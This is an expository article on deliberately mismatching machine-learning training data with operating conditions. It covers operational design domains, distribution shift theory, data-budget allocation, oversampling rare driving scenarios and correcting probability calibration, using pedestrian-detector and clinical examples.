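# Deliberately training machine learning models outside their intended operating conditions

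## Operating conditions, training data and the ways they can differ

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, developers collect examples, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters until the function's outputs fit those examples well. The usual advice is to use matched data, in which every condition appears as often as it does when the model is in use.

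Developers often go against this advice on purpose. They repeat rare dangerous cases, distort images, add pictures from a simulator, vary the simulator well beyond what is realistic, or include conditions in which the finished system must never run. These choices create a deliberate mismatch, which is a difference between the training data and actual use that the developer chose and can describe. Judging whether such a mismatch makes a system safer, and showing that it does, requires a few ideas from safety engineering and statistics.

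A car's pedestrian detector, which marks people in camera images, might have to work on city streets by day and night, in dry weather and rain, but not in snow or dense fog. If night rain makes up 1% of its operating time and the developer records 100,000 images in proportion to use, about 1,000 will show night rain, and only some of those will contain a pedestrian.

### Conditions and how often they occur

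The streets, hours and weather in that description form an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions for which engineers designed a system or a learned part of one. The term comes from road vehicles. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) quotes a definition that covers environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, along with traffic or road features that must be present or absent.

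In practice an ODD is mostly a table of parameters and their ranges, plus rules about how the parameters constrain each other. For example, a car's smallest turning radius depends on its speed. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster et al., 2026) describes driving on a rainy night as driving between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. with precipitation and cloud cover above zero. Rainy-night driving is a condition group, meaning a part of the ODD that developers count and test separately.

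Such a table contains no frequencies. Even when Christensen and colleagues construct ODDs directly from recorded data, the number of visits does not affect the shape of the domain. Their method merges near-identical records and keeps the count only as supporting evidence.

The operational profile gives the share of use that falls in each condition. Wiesbrock uses a toy example to show how much these shares matter. A program that tells dogs from cats correctly classifies 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester tries it on 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the program's accuracy on random photographs taken there is 90.7%. Both testers' figures are correct for their samples, and either tester could have obtained 90.7% by weighting the results for dogs and cats by the real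 ratio.

Profiles are harder to write down than this suggests, because conditions are often correlated. Suppose 30% of the car's driving happens at night and 5% in rain. If the two were independent, 1.5% of driving would happen on rainy nights. If the true figure is 1%, people drive less on wet nights. Wiesbrock asks the modeller only for the overall frequency of each condition and a function describing each dependency. An algorithm then computes the joint probabilities.

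### The whole system and its learned part

Aviation engineers and carmakers use the term "ODD" differently. In its concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls the operating conditions for the complete system the operational domain (OD). It reserves "ODD" for the learned part, which it calls the AI/ML constituent. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out that carmakers use "ODD" for the complete system.

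The learned part needs its own description because its inputs have properties that descriptions of the whole aircraft or car leave out. For a camera, EASA mentions brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The learned part's ranges may also be narrower than the system's, if the model does not perform well enough across the whole domain, or in exceptional cases wider, to improve the model's performance. For example, a car may have to brake for pedestrians in dense fog even though its camera detector's ODD excludes fog. Radar or some other part then has to cover those conditions.

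*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from aircraft takeoff. The learned component covers speeds from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The developers have too little data on takeoffs below sea level, so they give the model inside that component a smaller operational design domain (ODD), which starts at 0 feet. System-level limits do not always match the limits that matter in the data, as *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) also observes.

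EASA's definition of the ODD covers both the range and the distribution of each parameter, so it includes the operational profile. When judging a deliberate mismatch, it is better to separate the profile from the set of conditions, because a developer who trains on twenty times as much night rain as occurs in operation changes only the profile.

### What the same-distribution assumption buys

Developers divide their examples into three sets. The training set determines the parameters. The validation set guides choices that the training algorithm does not make, such as the number of layers in a neural network. Developers use the test set to evaluate the finished model, and for safety-related uses EASA wants it to share no data points with the other two.

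Training and test sets that share no images can still be too similar. Two frames a tenth of a second apart show the same person under the same street lamp, so a developer who shuffles the frames before dividing them ends up testing on near copies of the training data. EASA's definition of independence therefore also includes a degree of statistical independence. Assigning all the frames from a drive to the same set comes closer to meeting that requirement.

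The practice is based on the assumption that training examples, test examples and operational inputs all come independently from one probability distribution. Statisticians call such data "independent and identically distributed" (i.i.d.). The joint distribution, P(x, y), gives the probability of an input x occurring together with its correct answer y. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) treats defining this distribution as the foundation of both the learning process and the performance requirements.

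The assumption lets a developer treat the collected data as a fair sample of the future, and so use the error rate on the test set as an estimate of the error rate in use. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the two rates differ by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²) for n independent test examples. With 10,000 pedestrians in the test set, the rates agree to within 1.4 percentage points with 95% confidence. This holds for any model, whatever data the developer trained it on, provided the test set matches use.

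The guarantee covers the average over the whole profile and is much weaker for any one condition group. If people are out as much in night rain as at other times, about 100 of those 10,000 pedestrians appear in night rain, and the margin for that group alone widens to about 14 points. If the detector misses 20% of pedestrians in night rain and 2% everywhere else, its overall miss rate is 2.18%, which is hard to tell from 2%.

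For the training set the assumption does a different job. Training lowers the average error on the training examples, and if these match use, it tends to lower the average error in use too. Statistical learning theory can turn this into a formal bound. One that EASA cites limits the gap between error on the training data and error in use. With probability 1 − δ,

gap < √( (d·log(2n/d) + log(1/δ)) / n ),

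where n is the number of training examples and d, the VC dimension, measures how rich a variety of patterns the family of models can fit. For d of one million and a million training images, the formula permits a gap of about 83 percentage points, which is useless. EASA accepts that for large neural networks such bounds are often too loose without an unreasonable amount of data, and points to bounds from the testing phase as an alternative.

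A developer who trains on data that doesn't match operating conditions loses a largely theoretical guarantee and the simple argument that training optimizes the right average. Testing on unmatched data without correcting for the mismatch is more serious, because the developer then loses the estimate of operating performance that everyone relies on.

Wiesbrock is stricter and holds that training data must also be representative, because imbalanced data distort the model. The arithmetic of dogs and cats is a strong argument for representative test data, but it doesn't apply to training data, because the accuracy figure given to the customer isn't measured on the training set. Whether training data must be representative depends on how skewed data affect the finished model, which takes experiments to determine.

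### Three ways to depart from use

The mildest departure is to change how often conditions inside the operational design domain (ODD) appear in the training data. For example, a developer can raise the share of night-rain images from 1% to 20%, although the detector would encounter night rain anyway. A developer can also add inputs from outside the ODD, such as images of snowfall for a detector that must not operate in snow, or artificial inputs that only resemble the ODD. A rendered image of a wet street may show a time of day and a level of rainfall that the ODD permits, but no real camera would have produced exactly those pixels. One project may combine all three methods.

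Statisticians describe what changes more exactly by factoring the joint distribution as P(x)·P(y|x) or as P(y)·P(x|y), with each factorization giving a different kind of shift.

Under covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. Some inputs become more common, but the correct answer for each input does not change. For example, if it rains more at night, dark, wet images make up more of the data, but the correct label for an image of a pedestrian is still "pedestrian".

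Under prior shift, P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same. Suppose the detector classifies small patches of an image, and one patch in fifty contains a person. If a developer raises that share to one in two in the training data, pedestrians become more common but their appearance doesn't change. The two samples of dogs and cats differed in the same way.

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce, however rarely. If a team records only in dry weather, rainy images are outside the support of its data, and reweighting the dry images cannot add them.

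Changing frequencies does not change the support as long as no condition group drops to zero. This makes it the easiest departure to undo in principle, since anyone who knows the old and new frequencies can convert results between them. Inputs from outside the ODD enlarge the support. Artificial inputs shift it by an amount that is hard to measure, because the parameter table does not record differences in the pixels. An input can therefore satisfy every limit in the table and still be unlike anything in the training data. For this reason, *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* calls for the surrounding system to pass on only inputs that are both "in-ODD" and "in-distribution".

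### Nominal data, edge cases, corner cases and outliers

Engineers also sort data by position in the ODD. Kaakai and colleagues call data in the interior nominal and data outside the ODD outliers. In their scheme, an edge case lies on the boundary, with exactly one parameter at the highest or lowest value the ODD allows, and a corner case lies where such limits meet. The formal definition of a corner case requires only "at least one" extreme value, but the examples are all points where two limits coincide.

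For the takeoff model, whose ODD starts at sea level, Mach 0.1 at 0 feet is an edge case and Mach 0.4 at 0 feet is a corner case. Mach 0.4 at 1,300 feet below sea level is an outlier for the model but a corner case for the component that contains it. Some corners cannot occur. For example, an aircraft never stands still at 15,000 feet before takeoff, because no airport has a runway at that altitude. Kaakai and colleagues count these infeasible corners as outliers, which they would exclude from the training data, but they also allow a model's ODD to be wider than the system's domain for robustness.

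In road-vehicle work, "edge case" refers to something rare. BSI's *Edge case* (2022), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defines it as a rare but plausible value of a single parameter, and a corner case as a combination of such values. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) uses the term for a rare situation that still needs specific design attention, and which stops being an edge case once the designers have dealt with it. Usage also varies within aviation, where EASA's own glossary defines the term by rarity.

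The difference can affect which images the detector is trained on. Kaakai and colleagues would class moderate rain at 11 p.m. as nominal because it is well within every limit, but a road-vehicle engineer might well call it an edge case. A plan to "add edge cases to the training data" could therefore mean adding images of the heaviest rain that the ODD allows, or simply more images of ordinary night rain, so anyone reviewing the plan should ask which is intended.

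### Chosen and accidental departures

Much of the mismatch between training data and operating conditions is unintentional. EASA's list of causes includes using one camera in development and another in operation, collecting data from a single source, and discarding genuine data points as outliers. Operating conditions may also drift away from the training data after the model is released.

Sometimes the ODD itself is wrong. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff, so unless the developers exclude them, the range in operation extends to about Mach 0.5. Omitting a parameter is a worse error. The takeoff model's ODD includes only altitude and speed. According to Kaakai and colleagues, the Mach number falls in warmer air, and the model receives a pair of values that looks ordinary but does not fit the situation. They call such data "novelty". This is not covariate shift, because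 the correct answer has changed for a familiar input, and monitoring in operation may not catch it.

An advantage of a deliberate mismatch is that the developer can document it, but only if they know the operating profile. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) identifies a target distribution for each relevant ODD parameter before measuring how well a data set represents it. Without a target, a team cannot tell whether a data set with 20% night rain oversamples those conditions or accurately represents a very rainy city.

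Deliberately changing one property of the training data can change others too. To bring night rain up to 20% while keeping the other 99,000 images, the team needs 23,750 more night-rain images. Suppose it records them all over two weeks of November in one city. The data now also contain more umbrellas and dark coats, and the new images show only one make of street lamp. The team's records list only the change in frequency, but the images within the night-rain group have also changed, so converting results from the old frequencies to the new ones no longer gives the right answer.

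## Deciding whether to depart from matched data, and how far

Training on matched data optimizes average performance under the intended operating conditions, and collecting more of it keeps helping. For mismatched data, Masiha, Gohari and colleagues (2022), in *Learning under Distribution Mismatch and Model Misspecification*, derive an error bound that includes a term for the distance between the training and operating distributions, and more training data does not shrink that term.

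An upper bound only limits how large the error can get, though. A developer can't use it to identify the training distribution that gives the lowest error, which is often not the matched one.

### Training distributions that beat the test distribution

González and Abu-Mostafa (2015), in *Mismatched Training and Test Distributions Can Outperform Matched Ones*, showed that a model can do better when its training data come from a different distribution than its test data, even if nobody has tailored the training distribution to the rule the model must learn. González's doctoral thesis, *Optimal Data Distributions in Machine Learning* (2015), describes the simulations. The inputs were numbers between −1 and 1, drawn from 31 distributions, some uniform, some bell-shaped and some lopsided. For each pair of training and test distributions, González simulated 1,000 classification rules with 100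 data sets each. In 14% of pairs, mismatched training data gave better results than matched data more than half the time. When the task was to predict a number instead of a class, the figure was 30% with 100 training points, 21% with 500 and 20% with 3,000.

These counts also mean that a mismatch chosen without much thought usually doesn't help. Even when a mismatch does help, the gain can be tiny. In one worked example, the test inputs follow a bell curve around zero, and training on evenly spread inputs instead lowers the average squared error from 1.0440 to 1.0429 times the noise variance. Unpredictable noise accounts for 1 of each figure, so the avoidable error falls by about 2.5%.

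Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, worked out when a mismatch between the training and test distributions helps kernel regression, a family of methods that predict the answer for a new input from the answers for similar training inputs. A function called the kernel defines "similar". In their formula, the error is the error on test inputs drawn from the training distribution, plus a correction. The correction depends on a matrix that records how the patterns the method learns overlap on the test inputs. When the distributions match, the correction is zero. Otherwise it can be positive or negative, so a mismatch can hurt or help.

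They then used the formula to search for the best 30-image training set for telling handwritten 8s from 9s. The search gave most weight to typical digits, close to the average of their class. For larger training sets, the best distribution was flatter, and a distribution tuned for a small set could do worse than others when used for a large one. Such results don't necessarily support oversampling rare cases, because the best mismatch here made the training data more typical. The search also requires exact knowledge of the test distribution, which developers seldom have.

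### Would a better learner remove the advantage?

Both results are for a fixed learning method. A method better suited to matched data might have done just as well without the mismatch, in which case the developer needs a better algorithm and can keep the matched data.

Pérez-Guijarro (2025) answers this objection in *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* by allowing the best efficient learner for each training distribution, where "efficient" means that its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Matching the training distribution to the test distribution can still fail if one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of cryptography depends on them.

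The proof uses rules that turn a string of n bits into a single bit. Each rule has a secret key, also n bits long. Anyone with the key can compute the rule quickly, but without it no efficient algorithm can tell the outputs from coin flips. Pérez-Guijarro then changes each rule on n of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, so that it outputs the first bit of the key on the first of these inputs, the second bit on the second, and so on.

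A learner that trains only on the special inputs can read the key from them and compute the rule for every input. In use, all inputs are equally likely, so with n = 100 the chance that a matched example is one of the special inputs is about 8 × 10⁻²⁹. A learner trained on matched data will almost certainly never see one and can do no better than guess. The developer can choose the better training set without knowing the key, because the special inputs are the same for every key.

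The advantage disappears with unlimited computing time, since a learner could check every possible key against a modest number of matched examples. The example is also artificial. It works because a few inputs are vastly more informative than the rest, and Pérez-Guijarro leaves open whether more natural problems have this property. A photograph of a wet street, for instance, doesn't contain the parameters of a pedestrian detector. The distinction between how often an input occurs and how much a model can learn from it still applies to such problems.

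### Making a hard problem easier to learn

A somewhat more natural case is the parity problem. The input is a row of +1s and −1s, and the answer is the product of a hidden subset of them. If all rows are equally likely and the subset is large, the usual gradient-based training cannot learn the rule from inputs and answers alone in a reasonable time. Yin, Banerjee and Singh (2025), in *Data Shifts Hurt CoT*, consider training data in which the entries in the subset sometimes all take the same value, which reveals the subset. They prove that a one-layer transformer, a small version of the network behind language models, can then learn the rule in a single training step and apply it to any row.

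Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Shift is Good*, call such gains "positive distribution shift". Medvedev and other co-authors developed a wider framework under that name in 2026, which Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) explain and extend in *Learning through Internalization*. The aim is to find a training distribution that is easier to learn from and on which success guarantees success on the hard one. In their version, Tsilivis and colleagues first train a model on data containing every intermediate step of a parity calculation (a chain of thought), then remove the steps one at a time until the model answers directly. They prove that this works for a simplified transformer, although learning to answer directly from the start is computationally hard.

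The benefit may not extend beyond the target distribution. Tsilivis and colleagues also trained transformers to simulate simple state machines, such as counters that start again from zero. As they removed more of the intermediate steps, the models became less accurate on inputs drawn from a different distribution.

Changing the mix of training tasks can help too. A model that learns in context works out a new task from examples in its prompt, without changing its parameters. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer that learns straight-line relationships this way (*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, 2025). They found that training on the same distribution of tasks used in the test was not always best. Adding distinct training tasks helped or harmed performance depending on how well the training tasks aligned with the test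 tasks, and the same measure of alignment predicted the results of full transformers.

### Cases where mismatch hurts

The biased parity data have the opposite effect when the training data include a chain of thought. Each step multiplies two numbers, and the model has to learn which two. If the hidden entries all agree, every pair has a product of +1, so the examples don't distinguish the right pair from the wrong ones. Yin and colleagues prove that, with this training method, a stronger bias always makes the result worse, and that learning fails if the hidden entries always agree. A shift that makes the problem almost trivial for one training method can therefore cause another to fail.

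The broadest experimental evidence for matching comes from materials science. *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?* (Keane, Onwuli and colleagues, 2026) studied models that predict the energies and forces in groups of atoms. Each training example requires a quantum-mechanical calculation that takes a lot of computation, so it is important to choose examples well. The paper compared ten ways of selecting 10,000 to 640,000 structures from a pool of 1.16 million, using three kinds of model. Some methods balanced the chemical categories, while others picked structures as different from one another as possible. On test structures from the same pool, none consistently beat random sampling, which keeps the training data matched to the test data. Several of the methods that selected for diversity did considerably worse.

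Balancing by chemical formula was slightly worse than random sampling on the first test set but much better on a second, which had a different chemical make-up. In all six combinations of model and test set, error relative to random sampling rose as the chemistry of the training data moved away from that of the test data, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.89. Balancing helped on the second test set because it moved the chemistry of the training data closer to that of the test data.

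Medvedev and colleagues prove that some mismatch almost always helps when a model learns three or more groups independently. Unless extra data make no difference to any group, the matched proportions are best only in a vanishingly small set of special cases. This is compatible with Keane and colleagues' finding that random sampling is hard to beat, because the theorem guarantees only that a better mixture exists. A particular departure, such as complete balance, may not be an improvement.

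### Dividing a data budget between condition groups

For the pedestrian detector, the developer can afford 100,000 images and has to decide how many should show night rain. Suppose that the error rate in a condition group with n training images is A·n^(−a), where a larger a means that errors fall faster as data accumulate. If group g makes up a fraction p_g of use and each error there costs c_g, the total expected cost is

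Σ p_g · c_g · A · n_g^(−a).

At the best division, one more image must reduce this total by the same amount in every group. Otherwise the developer could lower it further by taking an image from one group and giving it to another. An extra image in group g saves about a·A·p_g·c_g·n_g^(−a−1), and setting these savings equal gives

n_g ∝ (p_g · c_g)^(1/(1+a)).

When all errors matter equally, the best shares lie between the operational profile and equal shares, at a point that depends on the exponent a. Medvedev and colleagues give the example of a student whose exam will be 90% European history and 10% Chinese history. With a = 1, the student should spend 25% of the time on Chinese history, which cuts the expected error by a fifth compared with a 90/10 split. With a = 1/2, the best share is 19%, and the error falls by only about 3%.

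Night rain makes up 1% of the detector's use. With a = 1/2, its weight is 0.01^(2/3) ≈ 0.046, compared with 0.99^(2/3) ≈ 0.993 for everything else, so it should get about 4.5% of the images. If a miss in night rain is 100 times as harmful as one elsewhere, perhaps because longer braking distances on wet roads make a collision more likely, the weights become 1 and 0.993, and night rain should get about half of the images.

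The miss rates used earlier, 20% in night rain and 2% elsewhere, happen to fit a single curve of this kind, with an error of about 6.32/√n. The curve gives the following results:

| Night rain's share of images | Miss rate in night rain | Miss rate elsewhere | Average miss rate | Cost per 100 pedestrians, with night-rain misses counted 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (matched) | 20.0% | 2.01% | 2.19% | 22.0 |
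| 4.5% | 9.5% | 2.05% | 2.12% | 11.5 |
| 50% | 2.8% | 2.83% | 2.83% | 5.6 |

Moving to 4.5% looks like an easy decision, as it halves the misses in night rain with almost no loss elsewhere. Moving to 50% raises the average miss rate by 29%, and whether that trade is acceptable depends entirely on the factor of 100. The best share would be 18% with a factor of 10 and 82% with a factor of 1,000. The factor is a judgement about harm that training data cannot supply, so the developer should record and defend it.

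The learning rate a matters less than one might expect. If all errors count equally, the best share is 2.1% for a = 0.2 and 9.1% for a = 1. If errors in the rare 1% of use count 100 times as much, the best share stays near 50% for any a, because that 1% then carries almost the same weight as the other 99%.

Images may also differ in price. If the budget is a sum of money and an image in group g costs k_g to record and label, the same argument gives n_g ∝ (p_g·c_g/k_g)^(1/(1+a)). If a night-rain image costs ten times as much as any other and all misses count equally, the best share of night-rain images falls from 4.5% to 1.0%, and matched data are the right choice.

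### How well the assumptions hold

The calculation assumes that all groups have the same learning curve and that training on images from one group does not affect performance on another. It also counts only distinct images, so repeating the same thousand many times would not have the same effect as adding new ones.

*Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) derives essentially the same formula for groups of people in a data set, but with a constant for how hard each group is to learn in place of the cost of an error. A developer can multiply the two, which gives more data to groups that are harder to learn.

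They also allow for some shared learning. In their model, a group's error has one part that depends on the group's own data, a second that depends on the size of the whole data set, and a floor that no amount of data removes. The second part doesn't depend on how the developer divides a fixed total, so the best division stays the same. Medvedev and colleagues reach the same conclusion for several standard models of shared learning. The formula fails if data from some groups improves detection in night rain more than data from others. Images of dry streets at night probably teach a detector more about night rain than images taken at noon, so some of the extra budget might be better spent on dry nights.

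The assumption that groups have equal learning curves is harder to defend. Rolf and colleagues fitted curves to five data sets. The exponents were similar for photographs of animals and vehicles, at 0.47 and 0.54, but for predicting whether someone had a high income, they were 0.018 for women and 0.21 for men. When exponents differ, the slowest-learning groups should get a larger share of the budget as it grows.

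One might therefore estimate the curves from a small pilot sample first. Rolf and colleagues tried this with 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres, and chose the split expected to minimise error in the worse group. On average, this gave lower error in that group than matched or equal shares did, without raising the overall error. But a single pilot of this size is too unreliable to set the share, because over ten repetitions the recommended share of one genre in a new set of 40,000 reviews ranged from almost nothing to 82%.

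The overall error is often flat near its minimum. Rolf and colleagues found that it changed little over a wide range of mixtures, while the error in individual groups could change considerably. The table has the same pattern between 1% and 4.5%. A developer can therefore often choose the share to protect a particular group without finding the exact optimum.

More recent work raises the more basic question of whether a group's share matters at all. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, took partly trained models and trained them further on data sets of a fixed size, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not this further training included any, but a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the further training included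 none from that source. Neither a group's rarity in the earlier training data nor the model's initial performance on that group reliably predicted which groups would benefit from a larger share.

A better predictor was how far apart the groups were in the model's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes from each image before giving an answer. If two groups overlap there, what the model learns from one also helps it with the other. Alloula and colleagues prove a version of this for when further training changes only the model's last layer, and their experiments support it more broadly. They also tried power-law curves like the one above, but the fits were so unstable that they used straight lines instead.

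This suggests an inexpensive check for the detector before anyone films in the rain. The developer can run the thousand existing night-rain images through the current model and see whether their representations are separate from those of dry-night images. If the two sets largely overlap, 3,500 more night-rain images may help no more than 3,500 images of any other kind.

### What to settle before departing

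A developer should start by naming the failure that the mismatch is meant to fix, in terms specific enough to test, such as "the detector misses 20% of pedestrians in night rain" rather than "the data lack difficult cases". If water drops on the lens hide people completely, extra images will use up the budget without reducing the error. Training the model with two or three different shares of night-rain images, while keeping the total number of images fixed, will show whether the miss rate changes.

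The developer also needs to decide how much worse the detector may become in other conditions. The table gives the estimated average decline across all of them, but performance on a small group, such as images taken in heavy rain at dusk, could decline more. Canatar and colleagues found that the best mixture for a small data set may be a poor one for a large data set, so the developer needs to reconsider a share chosen for 100,000 images if the data set grows to a million.

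Finally, the test has to be large enough to detect both the benefit and the harm. With 100 night-rain pedestrians in each of two independent test sets, differences of nearly 10 percentage points can easily arise by chance, so even a fall from 20% to 9.5% would be barely distinguishable from chance. In other conditions, with 9,900 pedestrians in each set, chance differences reach about 0.4 points. Sets of that size are large enough to detect a rise from 2.01% to 2.83%, but detecting a rise to 2.05% would take more than a million pedestrians. It is more realistic to set the largest acceptable increase beforehand, say half a point, and then test whether the actual increase is smaller.

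## Oversampling rare and dangerous cases

A developer who wants night rain to make up a larger share of training than it does of use can record new examples, repeat existing ones, or give existing ones more weight. All three require finding the rare cases first. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) cites an estimate that safety-critical interactions take up less than 0.03% of real driving time, or about four hours in 14,000.

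### Finding the cases

Incident reports describe real failures, but there are usually too few of them to train on. They are more useful for deciding what to look for in driving logs.

*WOD-E2E* (2025), a data set from the self-driving car company Waymo, came from such a search. Waymo started with logs covering millions of miles, most of them uneventful. It sorted them into eleven categories, such as construction zones, cyclists and vehicles cutting in, using hand-written rules and multimodal language models, which take images as well as text. The rules rely on labels that software adds automatically, such as the positions and predicted movements of other road users. This makes them hard to use for fixing a detector, because if the software missed a pedestrian in the rain, there is no label for a rule to match. Comparing the camera's detections with those from radar or lidar, or checking the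 moments when a safety driver took over, may recover some of these cases.

Another approach is to count how often terms occur in text descriptions of driving data. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) does this across 14 merged data sets and looks for terms that seldom occur, such as "police officer", "ship" and "geese". Rarity is a poor guide to danger, though, since a ship beside the road is usually harmless. Rarity also depends on when the cars recorded the data. In the data set that *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) introduces, 88% of scenarios take place in daylight, so any driving at night counts as rare.

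*nuReasoning* (2026) ranks scenes by what the driver has to do. An automatic evaluation scores each clip from 1 to 10, where 5 or 6 means the car must clearly adjust its behaviour and 9 or 10 means an imminent collision or something equally severe. Human experts accepted 81.72% of the clips that passed this screening, but this figure doesn't measure how many rare events the search missed.

Developers can also use the model's errors to choose new training examples. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) describes a process in which developers go back to improve the data or the training when a model fails verification. If they choose new examples by studying failures on the test set, they need a fresh test set afterwards, because they have tuned the model to the old one.

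*Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) used simulated failures to train a model that finds difficult segments in Waymo's recorded drives. Waymo routinely replays these drives in simulation under the control of experimental planners, the programs that decide how the car moves. The team trained the "difficulty model" on 5,600 replays in which a planner caused a collision or near miss and 80,000 in which none did. The model then scored millions of recorded segments without simulating each one. Because the failures came from several planners, the scores also identified segments that were hard for a new planner.

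### Collecting, repeating or reweighting

Only collecting new examples adds information. To raise night rain to 20% of the training set, the team would need 23,750 more images of it. Recording in proportion to normal use would mean collecting about 2.4 million images to get that many, so the team would have to send cars out on nights when rain is forecast. For some events, such as a child running into the road, nobody can responsibly stage enough real examples.

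Repeating existing images avoids the expense of collecting new ones. The 1,000 night-rain images reach a 20% share if each appears about 25 times in every pass through the data. But after 100 passes the network has trained on each of them nearly 2,500 times, and it can reduce its training error by memorizing details that don't help on other streets, such as a particular shop sign next to a particular pedestrian.

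*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) describes how this went badly wrong when a network was trained to tell blond from non-blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Balancing the two classes also repeated the few photographs of blond men. Over a long training run, accuracy on the worst-performing group collapsed, probably because the network had overfitted to those photographs. A night-rain collection may contain only a handful of wheelchair users, and each would also appear 25 times.

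Reweighting multiplies an example's contribution to the training error instead of repeating the example. It saves computation, but it doesn't avoid memorization, and the collapse occurred with weights too. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) notes that the two methods are mathematically equivalent on average. Training runs less smoothly with reweighting, however. If the network updates its parameters after every 32 images and 1% of images show night rain, 72% of updates include no night rain, and a weight of 25 causes sudden, large parameter changes in the rest.

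A developer can also change the proportions by deleting common examples. To make 1,000 night-rain images 20% of the dataset, the developer would keep only 4,000 of the other 99,000 images. Deletion is less wasteful when the common examples are very similar. Bronstein and colleagues found no significant difference between a planner trained on all their data and one trained on a random tenth of it.

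Developers often choose oversampling rates by rule of thumb. *Beyond the Beep* (2026) describes a system that predicts collisions from driving video. About 88% of its training material showed no collision or near miss, and the developers sampled two of these negative clips for every positive one. This made the ratio of positive to negative clips between three and four times as high as in the original material. A common compromise is to weight each class by the inverse square root of its frequency. For night rain, this gives an effective share of 9.1%.

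### What balancing does to probabilities

In the earlier example of prior shift, 2% of image regions contain a pedestrian during use, compared with half in the balanced training data. A network learns to output probabilities that fit its training data, so the detector overestimates the chance of a pedestrian almost everywhere. It loses its calibration, the agreement between a model's predicted probabilities and how often the predicted events happen.

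The error is easy to correct in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a region x holds a pedestrian are

P(x | pedestrian) / P(x | background) × class odds,

where the class odds are the share of pedestrian regions divided by the share of background regions. The fraction in front depends only on what pedestrians and background look like. If balancing leaves that alone, only the class odds differ between training and use, so

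corrected odds = stated odds × (operational class odds / training class odds).

Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) proved this for two classes. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, gives a formula for any number of classes. The formula multiplies the model's probability for each class by that class's frequency in use divided by its frequency in training, then rescales the results to sum to one.

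A score of 0.90 corresponds to odds of 0.90/0.10 = 9. The operational class odds are 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204, and the training odds are 1. Multiplying 9 by the ratio of operational to training odds gives corrected odds of 0.184, or a probability of about 0.155. Fewer than one in six regions with a score of 0.90 therefore contain a pedestrian. The probability reaches 50% only at a score of 0.98.

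The correction changes the detector's probabilities but not their order, so it can't make the detector better at telling pedestrians from lamp posts. Elkan therefore recommended training on the data as they come, without rebalancing, and then choosing the alarm threshold based on how harmful each kind of error is. If a miss is 49 times as harmful as a false alarm, the detector should raise an alarm whenever the true probability exceeds 1/(1 + 49), or 2%. A perfectly trained detector with balanced classes and the usual threshold of 0.5 flags exactly the same regions. Balancing a 2% class and keeping that threshold therefore treats a miss as 49 times as harmful as a false alarm, even if the developer didn't intend it.

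When the class frequencies in use are unknown, Saerens and colleagues estimate them from unlabelled data. Their method corrects the model's predicted probabilities using a first guess at the frequencies, averages the corrected probabilities for each class to get the next guess, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. They trained small neural networks on 500 artificial examples of each of two classes and tested them on samples with other proportions. When the true share of one class was 10%, the method estimated 14.7% on average and raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, compared with 94.0% when they supplied the true share.

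An error of that size matters more for a rare class. If the developer believes that 5% of regions contain a pedestrian when only 2% do, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.32 instead of 0.155.

### Evidence from clinical models

van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) measured the damage in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*. They used records of 3,369 premenopausal women who had surgery for a tumour in or near an ovary, 20% of which were malignant. From the patient's age, the size of the tumour and one feature of its structure, logistic regression models estimated the probability of cancer. The team trained models on 2,695 patients, either as recorded or balanced in one of three ways: deleting benign cases, repeating malignant ones, or creating artificial malignant cases between similar real ones, a method called SMOTE. They tested the models on the other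 674 patients.

Balancing barely changed how well the models ranked patients. In every version, a random patient with cancer had a 79% to 80% chance of receiving a higher score than a random patient without it. But balancing made the predicted probabilities too high. The calibration intercept, which is zero when predictions are right on average and negative when they are too high, was 0.06 or less without balancing and between −1.32 and −1.50 with it.

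The prior correction predicts this result. The training set had 518 malignant and 2,177 benign cases, and the logarithm of 518/2,177 is −1.44, so a patient whose true risk was 20% would be told it was about 51%. At referral thresholds of 30% or more, using the balanced models was worse than referring nobody, after weighing needless referrals against useful ones.

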